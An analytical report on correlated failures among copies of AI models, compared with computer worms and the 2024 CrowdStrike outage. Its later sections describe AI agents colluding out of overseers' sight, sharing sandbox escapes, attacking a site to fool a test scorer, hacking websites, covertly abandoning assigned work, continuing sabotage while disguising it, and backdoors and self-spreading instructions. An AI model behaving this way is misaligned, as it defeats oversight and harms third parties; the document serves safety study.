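A better model can fail less often and still have more correlated failures. On the hardest GAIA tasks, GPT-5's accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 6.6% for GPT-4o, but the correlation between failures was also higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.30. This pattern did not hold on FRAMES, where GPT-5 was the most accurate model and had the lowest correlation.

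Tests of more recent models show that the correlation can be strong but weakens easily. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Each model answered each question six times with no system prompt or tools, so the results reflect the weights and the sampling without any harness.

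OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and at least one of four tries was right 97.9% of the time. If its errors had been independent from one run to the next, the second figure would have been nearly 100%. When one run failed, there was about a 95% chance that the next three would fail too, which implies an r of at least 0.9. That chance was lower for the other models, including 59% for GPT-6.2 Sol, the second-best model, and 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came last. With independent errors, it would have been close to zero for Sol and about 3% for Flash-Lite.

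Kelly and colleagues also wrote the questions in families of four that posed the same task with different names, clause order or image layout. Among the twelve best models, the correlation between members of a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. When one of these models failed any question in a family, it usually had trouble with just one of the four and solved the other three on all six runs. Evidently, the models could do the task, but some detail of one version caused errors.

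Some triggers are easier to recognise. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed what was different, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a famous riddle whose key condition had changed. Anyone who altered a famous riddle in the same way could expect the same mistake.

Kelly and colleagues write that failure on one version only weakly predicts failure on another. That is a fair description of two questions, but a weak correlation still matters in a large population. If 10,000 instances each received a different version of one task, and r were between 0.09 and 0.20, they would count as only 5 to 11 independent copies. Real workloads vary much more than four versions of a puzzle, so their correlation is probably lower. The puzzles are also unusual because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that had made some model fail.

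Older evidence suggests that shared errors make up more of the total as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models of different sizes a set of science and trivia questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 random samples and compared them with the answer the model gave when sampling was off. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

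This is a problem for a common safeguard, which is to ask the model again and distrust any answer that changes. Tan and colleagues found that a detector of this kind did about as well as guessing, or worse, on self-consistent errors. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Kelly and colleagues' results only partly fit the trend, because nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's few remaining errors were persistent, but this was not true of GPT-6.2 Sol's. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model failed on every run.

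Copies of a model also share errors when they estimate quantities. In 1907 Francis Galton found that when fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox, their median guess was within 0.8% of the correct weight, because individual errors cancelled out. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried to reproduce the effect by having copies of small open models estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. A bias shared by all copies of a model accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging their answers reduced the error by only about 6%.

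Copies of a model can fail on the same question but give different wrong answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer before they had communicated. The agreement score was about 0.97 on difficult multiple-choice questions but 0.51 on arithmetic with large numbers, where there are many possible wrong answers. Differing wrong answers are easier to catch than identical ones, because anyone who compares them can see that something is wrong.

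### Whether copies also share their goals

Copies of an AI model could share goals as well as mistakes. AI safety researchers call a model aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Since 2020 they have debated an argument that advanced AI systems will be homogeneous, with either nearly all of them aligned or nearly all misaligned.

The argument starts from the cost of training a leading model, which is far higher than the cost of running it. Whoever trains the first very capable model can therefore afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Competitors who train their own will imitate the method that worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. If developers use the first system to help build its successors, those will probably resemble it. Less careful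 developers will enter the field later, with weaker systems.

If this is right, people could not rely on aligned systems to restrain misaligned ones, because the two would not exist at the same time. People might also get no early warning of a system that deceives its developers. A single deceptive system that expected a different system to replace it might act too soon and expose the problem. Copies with the same hidden goal would have less reason to hurry, because their replacements would probably share it. They could wait and act together when nobody could stop them. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether the first system was aligned.

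Critics asked what exactly would be homogeneous. Developers might all use the same learning method but fine-tune their models (train them further) on different data for different jobs, which could change the models' goals as well as their skills. Supporters replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly specifies which task to do and does not change whether the model is really trying to do it.

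The critics also doubted that similar systems would cooperate so easily. People are very alike yet often fail to cooperate, and even identical systems could come into conflict if each wanted something for itself. The critics expected people to discover the deception, since some systems would be bad at it. A supporter compared the situation to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even though the discontent has grown gradually.

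Later surveys accept the economic part of the argument. Hammond and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that only well-resourced developers can build leading models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar ones. Anwar and colleagues (2024) called this property "foundationality" in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, and wrote that shared components might help agents cooperate but could also make them fail together. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, quotes the two surveys in its entries *Homogeneity and correlated failures* and *Foundationality May Cause Correlated Failures*, respectively.

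It is less certain that copies with the same weights will behave the same way. If training has given a model a bad goal, every copy has it, so "all or none" is true in that sense. But whether the copies act on it together depends on their contexts. Kelly and colleagues showed that a model can succeed on one version of a task and fail on the next with the same weights, so a bad tendency might first appear in a few unusual conversations. Those cases would give people the warning that, according to the argument, they won't get.

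But counting mugs is a poor test of goals. If a model pursued one aim in many different situations, its copies' behaviour would be far more correlated than their errors in reading a photograph. If the model also waited for an opportunity, the copies would behave well for a long time and then fail together, as when one rare event stops all 10,000 programs. A good record is least informative in that situation. The argument is weaker still for different models, because separate training runs would have to produce the same hidden goal.

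### Using one copy to check another

When a company asks one copy of a model to check another's work, a cautious rule from AI safety research is to treat the copies as a single source of information. Copies tend to respond the same way to the same input, and deceptive copies might support each other's answers even when their inputs differ.

The measurements come close to justifying the rule for repeated questions, since any number of copies counted as between one and about three in Mustahsan and colleagues' tests. The rule may be too strict when the checker has a different task, such as looking for an error in a calculation instead of repeating it. The weak correlation between versions of one puzzle suggests that changing the task can expose a mistake that repetition would not. Changing the model is a partial remedy at best. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges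 built on different models counted as only about two.

The same line of research proposes precautions against deception that could work even on copies. Developers can restrict what the copies communicate, deny them a shared clock to make it harder to time a joint action, and rerun a copy from a saved state to see what it does when circumstances change.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, advise organisations that run several agents to watch for two separate problems. In what they call monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, even before they interact. Conformity bias arises when agents interact and reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

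Copies of an AI model can lose most of their independence when they talk to each other. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three AI agents answered questions and then reconsidered their answers. When each agent reflected alone, the three were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, but after twelve rounds of debate they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07.

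Bertalanič and Fortuna saw a similar drop with 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on hard arithmetic. Measured by the variety of their answers, the copies were equivalent to about six independent ones when each revised its work alone, but only 1.8 when they read one another's answers. One copy's chance error can therefore spread to the whole group, even if the others would have avoided it on their own.

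## Worms, and whether faults can spread between AI instances

Computer worms are the best-measured faults that spread from one machine to another, because infected machines send their attacks over the open internet, where researchers can count them.

### The epidemic equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, borrowed an equation from the study of epidemics to describe a worm that attacks addresses at random. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far. Let b be the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean. Later, some of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only b(1 − i) new ones per hour. The infected share therefore grows at this rate:

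di/dt = b·i(1 − i)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, in which T is the time when the worm has reached half of the vulnerable machines:

i = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − T)))

Early on, 1 − i is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially. The number of new infections per hour peaks when half the machines are infected, then falls as fewer clean machines remain. The climb from 1% to 99% infected takes about 9.2/b hours, regardless of population size.

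The size of the population still matters, because it affects b. For a worm that picks addresses at random:

b = addresses tried per hour × (vulnerable machines / all addresses)

The fraction in brackets is the density of vulnerable machines. Uniform software speeds up a worm by raising this density. If half the owners of vulnerable machines switched to different software, b would fall by half and the outbreak would take twice as long. The owners who switched would be safe, but the worm would still reach the other half.

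This equation has no threshold below which an outbreak dies out, like the 43% share that Geer cited. A threshold appears only if people clean infected machines while the worm is spreading. The equation also assumes that every machine can reach every other, but firewalls block many of these connections.

### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software, through a vulnerability that a security company had published a month earlier. The first version, which appeared in July 2001, was itself a monoculture, and it barely spread because every copy had the same flaw. Its random-number generator started from the same value on every machine, so all the copies worked through the same lists of addresses and mostly found machines that others had already attacked.

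On 19 July a corrected version infected more than 359,000 machines. The number doubled about every 37 minutes, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Staniford and colleagues estimated the infection rate, b, at 1.8 per hour, which implies that the worm took about five hours to go from 1% to 99% of the vulnerable machines. It stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had intended, except on some machines with inaccurate clocks. These kept it active until 1 August, when it started spreading widely again.

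The second time, b was 0.7. The worm's code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that patching had cut the number of vulnerable machines to a little under 40% of what it had been. This illustrates how the density of vulnerable machines affects a worm's speed, but it doesn't test the equation, since nobody counted the vulnerable machines separately.

A few days later another author released an unrelated worm, Code Red II, which used the same flaw but could infect only Windows 2000. It crashed computers running Windows NT instead, so the difference between the two systems prevented infection but not failure.

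Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. The number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, infecting at least 75,000. Slammer spread faster because it could search faster, even though its vulnerable machines were about five times scarcer than Code Red's. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single short message that needed no reply, and an infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second on average. After three minutes, infected machines were sending so many messages that they clogged the networks, and growth fell below what the equation predicts.

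The Slammer outbreak began shortly before 05:30 Greenwich time on a Saturday. Many sites were blocking the worm's messages within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, because the messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed for anything else. This relieved the networks but came too late to protect the computers, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. To protect even half of them, engineers would have had to notice the worm, identify it and block it worldwide within a few minutes. Only a measure already in place could have worked, such as the six-month-old patch or an automatic defence.

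The Slammer worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and it disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. At many infected sites, every computer lost its internet connection, including those without the flaw.

A rule like the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would not have slowed Slammer enough. If half as many machines had run SQL Server, the equation suggests that the worm would have needed about twenty minutes instead of ten, still well within the hour. The machines running other software would have kept working, apart from the network trouble. In a fast outbreak, then, diversity helps mainly by letting more machines survive.

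### Witty and small populations

Attackers once had little reason to write worms for unpopular software, since a random search would seldom find a vulnerable machine. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues warned that being unpopular no longer protected software, because a worm that could infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a smaller population of 20,000 in under an hour.

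In March 2004, the Witty worm attacked firewalls and other security products made by one American company, Internet Security Systems. Only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, or one in roughly 360,000 internet addresses, yet Witty infected most of them within 45 minutes. It appeared a day after the flaw became public, so even careful owners had little time to install the patch. It also destroyed data by overwriting random parts of each machine's disk until the machine crashed.

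| Worm | Machines infected | Approximate density | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (July 2001) | more than 359,000 | 1 in 12,000 addresses | doubled in about 37 minutes |
| Slammer (January 2003) | at least 75,000 | 1 in 57,000 addresses | doubled in 8.5 seconds |
| Witty (March 2004) | about 12,000 | 1 in 360,000 addresses | reached most targets in 45 minutes |

Witty counts against the version of the monoculture thesis that blamed Windows' market share. A worm that searches fast enough can cause an epidemic even through a product on a tiny share of the world's computers, and limits on dominant suppliers would not have applied to Internet Security Systems. Witty fits Geer's later definition much better, because the victims shared a vulnerability and owners of other firewalls were safe. Market share still determined how many computers the outbreak could reach. In both the Witty outbreak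 and the CrowdStrike outage twenty years later, the failure was in extra protection that the victims had bought.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In May 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries, encrypted their files and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many machines still didn't have it. This time a human response did help. Within hours, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm tried to contact before doing anything else. Every new copy was programmed to shut down if that address responded, so one person could stop them all.

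NotPetya struck the following month. Attackers had broken into the servers of the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its update channel to deliver the worm, so installing updates promptly exposed customers to infection. This was much like the rigged update that Strassmann had imagined in 2004, except that the vendor was small. Inside each network, NotPetya spread through the same flaw as WannaCry and with passwords it collected from infected machines, so one weak computer could endanger fully patched ones. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

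### The argument that misalignment could spread

Slammer infected computers that ran code sent to them over a network. AI models act on text instead, so one instance could pick up a bad tendency from something another wrote. A 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls this the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers' aims.

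The argument starts with a model that behaves well in nearly every situation but badly in a few that testers never try, such as a very ambitious real-world task. After deployment, one instance meets such a situation and adopts a bad goal. It leaves traces in shared code, a memory file or a website, and other instances read them and behave the same way. The model doesn't need to deceive its testers, because there is almost nothing to find during testing.

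Some goals would spread better than others. An instance that only wants to finish its current task gains little by influencing later instances, but one with a long-term goal gains helpers by passing that goal on. Redwood Research's essay *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* pointed out that many such long-term goals are dangerous. A few odd conversations that might otherwise serve as a warning could spread one of these goals to many other instances.

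The essay's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X. That persona spread openly. Redwood Research thought the spread of a hidden plan, which would be far more dangerous, was still quite unlikely with the models of the time because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

Of the five developers whose safety documents the essay reviewed, only Anthropic had discussed the risk for a particular model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was using heavily for its own research and programming. An instance that adopted a bad goal could try to pass it on through code, internal messages or social media, but automatic monitors or employees may read all of this text. If a large piece of unusual information reached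 hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably see it. A first attempt would also probably fail or be detected. Anthropic therefore rated the remaining risk as low.

The assessment conceded that detection within days helps only if the harm takes days or people can undo it. It also conceded that agents that communicate over the open internet are harder to monitor, although Mythos Preview was not yet in wide use. Redwood Research largely agreed with the assessment, but objected that it relied on the model being poor at planning, which might soon change, and that the report's overall conclusions never mentioned this kind of spread.

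By August the claim that somebody would notice looked weaker. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's next report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed to an evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

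### A path between instances

Like a worm, a fault can spread between AI instances only if they have some way to reach one another. Developers can try to isolate instances, but this failed in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to learn how to fool the program that scored their tests.

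The conditions were unusual. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, about 95% were instances of one unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests. The agents that joined the attack did so to help their "peers", even though they had identified it as unethical and outside their task.

It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour spread from agent to agent, because instances with the same weights and equally hopeless tasks may start looking for ways to cheat without encouragement. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without contact, and another agent later copied the idea. The attack seems more likely to have spread between agents. Participation among the active agents rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way in, and agents new to the message board quickly joined the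 attack.

Anthropic found two problems that recurred across its own cybersecurity incidents. Claude tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it took harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A tendency in the shared weights could explain why these problems recurred without any contact between instances.

Agents also met on public websites. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that agents describing themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on a German wiki over six weeks. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. TechSpot reported that one agent said it had used a workaround 14 minutes after another posted it. That is slow compared with the Slammer worm, and a person watching the page could have stepped in, but the exchanges went on for weeks. Axios' *Researchers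 playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found more meeting places.

### Memory that persists

A computer infected with a worm stays infected until someone cleans it, but a fault in one AI instance can persist after that instance's task ends only if it is preserved in a record that later instances read.

In an Anthropic experiment, a change in behavior spread between agents through a shared notebook. The company had asked a group of agents to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave, so that it could study them. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) recounts that one agent became uneasy, decided to only refine existing methods, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents read it and did the same. The automatic scores looked normal, and Anthropic learned of the change three days later, when someone wondered why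 progress was slow and read the notebook.

Mowshowitz doubted that this was a failure of alignment, because the agents had some reason to be wary of the task. But a harmful decision could have spread through the notebook in the same way. The case also differs from Slammer, which was obvious at once and too fast to stop. Anyone who opened the notebook during those three days could have corrected the agents.

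Cleaning up the record may not be enough if agents keep reinfecting each other. Suppose people clean a share g of the infected agents in each round of contact. The epidemic equation becomes:

di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − g·i

If g is larger than b, the infection dies out. Otherwise it settles at a share of 1 − g/b.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applied a model of this type to self-propagating instructions, meaning text that leads an agent to pass the same text on to others. Its hypothetical population was 40,000 agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, each in contact with five others per round. With one highly compliant AI model, 84% of attempts succeeded, which makes b equal to 5 × 0.84, or 4.2. The instructions reached nearly all the agents in seven or eight rounds. Cleaning half the infected agents every round did not stop the outbreak, and by the equation about 88% of agents would remain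 infected. *AgentWorm* concluded that the reliable remedy is to prevent the instructions from persisting.

These figures are a projection that assumes any agent can contact any other, whereas most agents work for separate owners and rarely interact. The success rate came from experiments, but nobody has observed an outbreak on this scale.

### Susceptibility

An instance's context partly determines whether a text misleads it, and an instance that inherits half-finished work may be especially easy to mislead.

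The UK's AI Security Institute tested something close to this, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes. Mythos Preview did not turn to sabotage when it started a task from the beginning. But when testers gave it a record of sabotage under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models and often disguised what it was doing. Tests that always begin with a clean record would miss this weakness.

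Uniformity matters here for the same reason it did with worms. Suppose that, in the OpenClaw example, only some agents ran the compliant model, the rest were immune, and half of the infected agents were cleaned each round. The outbreak would die out only if fewer than about 12% of all agents ran the compliant model. A 50% limit on any one model's share would be far too high to stop it.

Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because the other agents might not be immune. An attack on SQL Server doesn't work on a different database, but many models can follow the same English instruction. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied instructions that spread through agents' saved files and developed some that worked on several agent platforms. Differences between harnesses may therefore offer less protection than differences between operating systems did.

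Instances of one model can also restart an outbreak after the messages that spread it are erased. OpenAI's agents had been using an earlier message board before the July attack. On 6 July the company replaced the system that held it, which erased all the messages. It restarted its tests the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had set up another board, whose founder apparently knew nothing of the first. A worm cannot return once its last copy is gone unless someone releases it again, but the agents' tendency to look for each other was still in the model's weights.

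## The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024, step by step

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed after receiving the same file from CrowdStrike. The flaw behind the crashes had been on customers' machines for nearly five months, and tests, an automatic check and four earlier releases had not exposed it.

### What the Falcon sensor does

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called the sensor, which runs on each customer's laptops, desktops and servers. The sensor watches other programs for behaviour that suggests an attack. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company regularly sends the sensors new settings so that they can recognise new threats (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). The sensor also contains machine-learning models, but these had no part in the crash.

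Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, where a failure usually halts the whole machine. Security companies accept this risk partly because the kernel gives their software a wide view of the system and protection from tampering. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) adds that kernel code can sometimes run faster than an ordinary program and can load early, before malware that hides in the startup process.

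Microsoft nevertheless argued that security products could do much of their work outside the kernel. A small kernel component would collect data and block threats, while an ordinary program would read content files and manage updates. If that program crashed, Windows could restart it.

Members of Congress asked Meyers about this alternative at a hearing in September 2024. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), he replied that kernel access was the most effective way to watch for threats and stop attackers from disabling security tools. When Representative Laurel Lee suggested it was not the only way, he called it the industry standard. His answer explains why a sensor needs some code in the kernel, but not why that code has to read each new content file. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company,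 had removed code from the kernel after its own faulty update caused crashes in 2007.

### Program code and rapid content

CrowdStrike changes what the sensor does in two ways. The first is to occasionally release a new version of the program. CrowdStrike tests each version extensively, installs it on its own machines and gives it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

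CrowdStrike also sent updates as Rapid Response Content, which consists of settings that specify the behaviour to look for. It issued 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers in a single session. A cautious customer who stayed two versions behind on the program still received the newest content along with everyone else.

The company sent content this quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and it regarded content as safer than a new program. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stressed that the file was configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but code in the kernel read the data and acted on it, so a new file could make the program do something it had never done before. Shaw's keynote address to software engineers, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), used the outage to illustrate that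 data matters as much as code in real systems, although developers validate it less often.

Each kind of content follows a template, which is part of the program and works like a blank form. CrowdStrike's analysts describe a suspicious event by filling in each field with either a pattern that some detail of the event must match or a wildcard, which matches anything. A sensor component called the Content Interpreter then compares the completed form with what is happening on the machine.

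### The 21st field

CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor on 28 February 2024. It included a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a normal Windows feature that lets programs on the same computer communicate (CrowdStrike, *Glossary of Terms*, 2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch in this template. The template defined 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20 to the interpreter. The mismatch caused no problems as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, because the interpreter did not have to inspect the missing value.

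The developers had picked 12 automated test cases to represent normal use, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The template also passed a stress test using content that matched any possible value. This is a sensible way to check whether many matches will overload a machine, but it is unlikely to reveal that a value is missing.

| Date in 2024 | What CrowdStrike did | 21st field |
|---|---|---|
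| 28 February | Released sensor 7.11 with the new template | Defined, but the sensor supplied no value |
| 5 March | Ran the stress test and released the first content | Wildcard |
| 8 to 24 April | Released three more pieces of content | Wildcard |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Released two more pieces of content | One required a specific match |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | Replaced the file | No longer caused crashes |

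The July content was meant to detect malicious named pipes that attackers had recently begun using, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). It arrived in a file called Channel File 291. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named pipe activity, the interpreter tried to read the 21st value.

The 20 real inputs were stored as a row of 20 memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. The interpreter read the 21st position, which held unrelated data, and treated that data as another address. The address passed the program's check that it was not zero, but it did not point to valid memory. Because the program was running in the kernel, Windows halted the whole machine and displayed a blue error screen. Microsoft reached the same diagnosis from customers' crash reports.

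Checking the length of the row would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July. The interpreter was supposed to handle bad content without crashing, but it could not recover from this error.

The July file exposed a flaw that had been in every copy of the sensor program since February. CrowdStrike's longer analysis supports this reading, because the file followed the template's definition and the program did not. CrowdStrike later changed the program to supply all 21 inputs for that reason. The company's simpler explanations make the file sound like the original mistake. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) described a sensor that expected 20 inputs and an update that provided 21, and Meyers wrote of "an extra input".

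### Why withdrawing the file did not revive crashed machines

CrowdStrike replaced the file 78 minutes after releasing it, which protected Windows machines that had been switched off or disconnected during that time. Mac and Linux machines were not at risk because they did not use Channel File 291.

A crashed machine still had the bad file on its disk. When it restarted, the sensor loaded early, as designed, read the file and crashed Windows again. The corrected file was available over the internet, but CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert* (2024) acknowledged that some machines might not stay online long enough to receive it. Microsoft's support note *KB5042421* described a "continual restarting state".

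Some customers fixed machines by restarting them repeatedly, presumably because the corrected file sometimes downloaded before the next crash. On other machines, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand, which could require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike and Microsoft later automated much of this work, but the disruption still lasted for days, even though CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update after 78 minutes.

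A machine can receive a corrected update only if it works well enough to download it. The sensor starts early in the boot process to help it detect attackers, so an affected machine could crash again before it had downloaded the fix.

### A checker with the same mistaken assumption

A program called the Content Validator inspected new content before each release. It checked the July content against the template's definition, which listed 21 inputs, and approved the content. At the hearing, Meyers said that the validator had been in use for more than a decade and that staff had followed the company's process.

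Meyers compared the failure to moving a chess piece to a square that did not exist. The validator had approved the file because it relied on a definition that included an input the sensor did not supply, and repeating the check would have produced the same approval. The company needed a check that did not depend on that definition. The obvious one was to load the file into a real sensor on a test machine, which would very probably have crashed.

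Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software, gives a formula for this problem. Let b be the chance that a builder introduces a certain kind of flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that a checker misses it. Both vary from one situation to another, and:

Chance that a flaw escapes = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to fail in the same situations as the builder. Suppose b and t both average 10%. If they vary independently, a flaw escapes in 1% of situations. If the builder and the checker always fail in the same tenth of situations, a flaw escapes in 10%, and the checker catches none of the builder's mistakes.

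Ghanem adds that an error in a specification passes every check that compares the product only with that specification. CrowdStrike's template definition contained a similar error, since it misstated what the sensor would supply. The case also qualifies Ghanem's suggestion of using conventional, deterministic tools as independent checks on AI-written code. The Content Validator was a conventional tool, and it missed the flaw because it compared the file with the incorrect definition.

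### Why earlier successes were weak evidence

CrowdStrike said it trusted the July release because of the stress test in March, the validator's approval and the earlier successful releases. None of the three tested whether the sensor could supply a 21st value, although they look like separate pieces of evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes it possible to say how much the earlier releases should have counted:

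Odds of a flaw after a success = odds before × (chance of success if the flaw exists / chance of success if it doesn't)

With a wildcard in the 21st field, a release would avoid this crash whether or not the flaw existed. So the fraction is 1, and the four successful releases should not have changed anyone's estimate of the odds.

The number of machines made no difference, because each machine running the content repeated the same uninformative test. If all 8.5 million had run it from 5 March until 19 July, they would have accumulated more than a billion machine-days without this crash.

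The company's longer record was better evidence, though only about its releases in general. At 10 to 12 updates a day, CrowdStrike would have issued roughly 40,000 in a decade, and Meyers knew of no earlier case of this problem, which suggests a very low failure rate per release. But at that pace, even one failure in 40,000 releases would mean about one a decade, and each could reach every customer at once.

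A test is informative if a flawed program would respond to it differently from a sound one. CrowdStrike has since created automated tests that use a non-wildcard value in each field of every template.

### Other outages with the same pattern

The CrowdStrike crash combined a latent flaw in every copy of the software, a later trigger that reached all the copies together, and a checker built on the same mistaken assumption as what it checked. The first two recur in other outages. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a 2025 Google Cloud failure, in which a policy update triggered a memory fault in recently released code, and likens its cause to CrowdStrike's. Cloudflare's service for looking up internet addresses also failed for about an hour that year, when a configuration change activated an earlier, dormant error.

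An update with wrong instructions can do damage even when the program works as designed, so removing latent flaws from the program would not prevent it. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) recounts how a McAfee update deleted important Windows files in 2010. George Kurtz, who later co-founded CrowdStrike, was McAfee's chief technology officer at the time.

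### What has a counterpart in AI

CrowdStrike's analysis covers one security product, so applying it to AI models is an interpretation. AI research supports parts of the comparison.

The mismatch in sensor 7.11 resembles a tendency in a model's weights that appears only with certain inputs. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs into code when a trigger was present, and the model kept doing so after further safety training. This suggests that a flaw can survive a process meant to remove it. The researchers planted the tendency on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such tendencies arise by accident.

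The counterpart of Channel File 291 could be a new system prompt, tool or shared document. Companies can change these without altering the model's weights, so they may be tempted to test the changes less thoroughly. An outside event could also trigger a shared flaw. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents built on one model fail together, their agreement might make their answers look reliable.

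A trigger of this kind could reach many businesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, attributes 80% of the market to three model providers, but notes that most developers keep a backup with another provider. These developers are better placed than Falcon's customers were, because a second security product on the same machine would have been useless once Windows had stopped. However, a backup helps only if someone notices that the first model is failing.

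It may also be harder to find out who is affected by a flaw in an AI model. CrowdStrike published a search that customers could run to list the machines that had received the bad file. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers and regulators have difficulty monitoring all the applications that depend on a model.

The Content Validator's closest counterpart in AI is a model that evaluates another model's work. Research that Ghanem cites found that such evaluators tend to favour their own output, and that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often an evaluator misses the other model's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that somebody else planted. If it misses the other model's flaws much more often, the two models share a blind spot.

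Using a different model as the evaluator would not always solve this. If a developer trains one model to follow written rules and uses another to grade it by the same rules, both may miss a danger that the rules omit.

### What has no counterpart in AI

The crash has no close equivalent in an AI model. The bad file caused a deterministic failure, meaning the same input reliably produced the same result, in a part of the system that could crash the rest of it. A model usually produces its answers by sampling, and a wrong answer does not stop the server. Shaw argues that because generative AI is statistical, any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic.

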